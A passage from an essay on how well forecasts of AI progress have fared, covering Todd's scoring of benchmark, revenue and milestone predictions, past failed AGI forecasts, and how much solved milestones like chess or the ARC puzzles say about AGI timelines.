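Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to expect whatever these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

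| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
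| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he had placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he had read the scores on the wrong scale. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so rapid progress can be easy to miss when scores are low.

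The last row matters most for conditional forecasts. Forecasters misjudged when AI would pass the milestones but correctly predicted that the economy would look much the same. Anyone who expected large economic effects soon after AI could solve famous mathematical problems would have had to predict those effects decades earlier once the first proofs came. The proofs are only months old, so it is early to judge, but Todd's scores suggest both that the milestones came sooner than forecast and that the lag between them and the economic effects is longer than such a person would have expected.

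Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI that had failed by 2012. These had most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, about as far as newer predictions did. Among old and new predictions together, 34% of those by experts and 39% of those by other people fell in the 16 to 25 year range. Forecasts of AGI have often been too early, while recent forecasts of milestones have been too late. Both errors would follow if people overestimate how hard each milestone is and how much else will follow from reaching it.

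### How much a few cases can test

To call a problem AI-complete is to claim that solving it requires AGI, so a single system that solves it and clearly isn't AGI refutes the claim. Deep Blue did this for chess as soon as it won. The record is much less informative about claims that AGI will follow within some number of years. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 29 years ago and the Winograd schemas were solved about seven years ago, but the original ARC puzzles were solved only two years ago, and the five-minute version of Turing's test was passed even more recently. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% probability to AGI arriving within five years of each solution. The five years would have passed only for chess and the Winograd schemas. If both forecasts failed, that would be mild evidence against the forecaster, since both would fail 9% of the time even if the 70% was right and the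 cases were independent.

But nobody made those forecasts. Newell, Shaw and Simon set no deadline, so a reader could still believe that chess was an early step and that AGI is coming. Christiano's forecast about the mathematics olympiad is a rare exception that includes a condition, a probability and a date. The condition was met in 2025, but the forecast is about 2040.

The lag also depends on how AGI is defined. If Agüera y Arcas is right that the first large language models were AGI, Levesque's claim about the Winograd schemas was correct and the lag was close to zero. If Huang is right, AGI arrived about 21 months after the original ARC puzzles were solved. By the stricter definitions most forecasters use, AGI has not yet arrived.

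Hindsight also affects the choice of cases. People remember chess because it led to so little, and LeCun's table because the answer came so quickly. A fairer test would start from lists that set out which problems count before the results were known, such as Cremer and Whittlestone's milestones or Newman's signs of the fast path, though neither list gives a lag.
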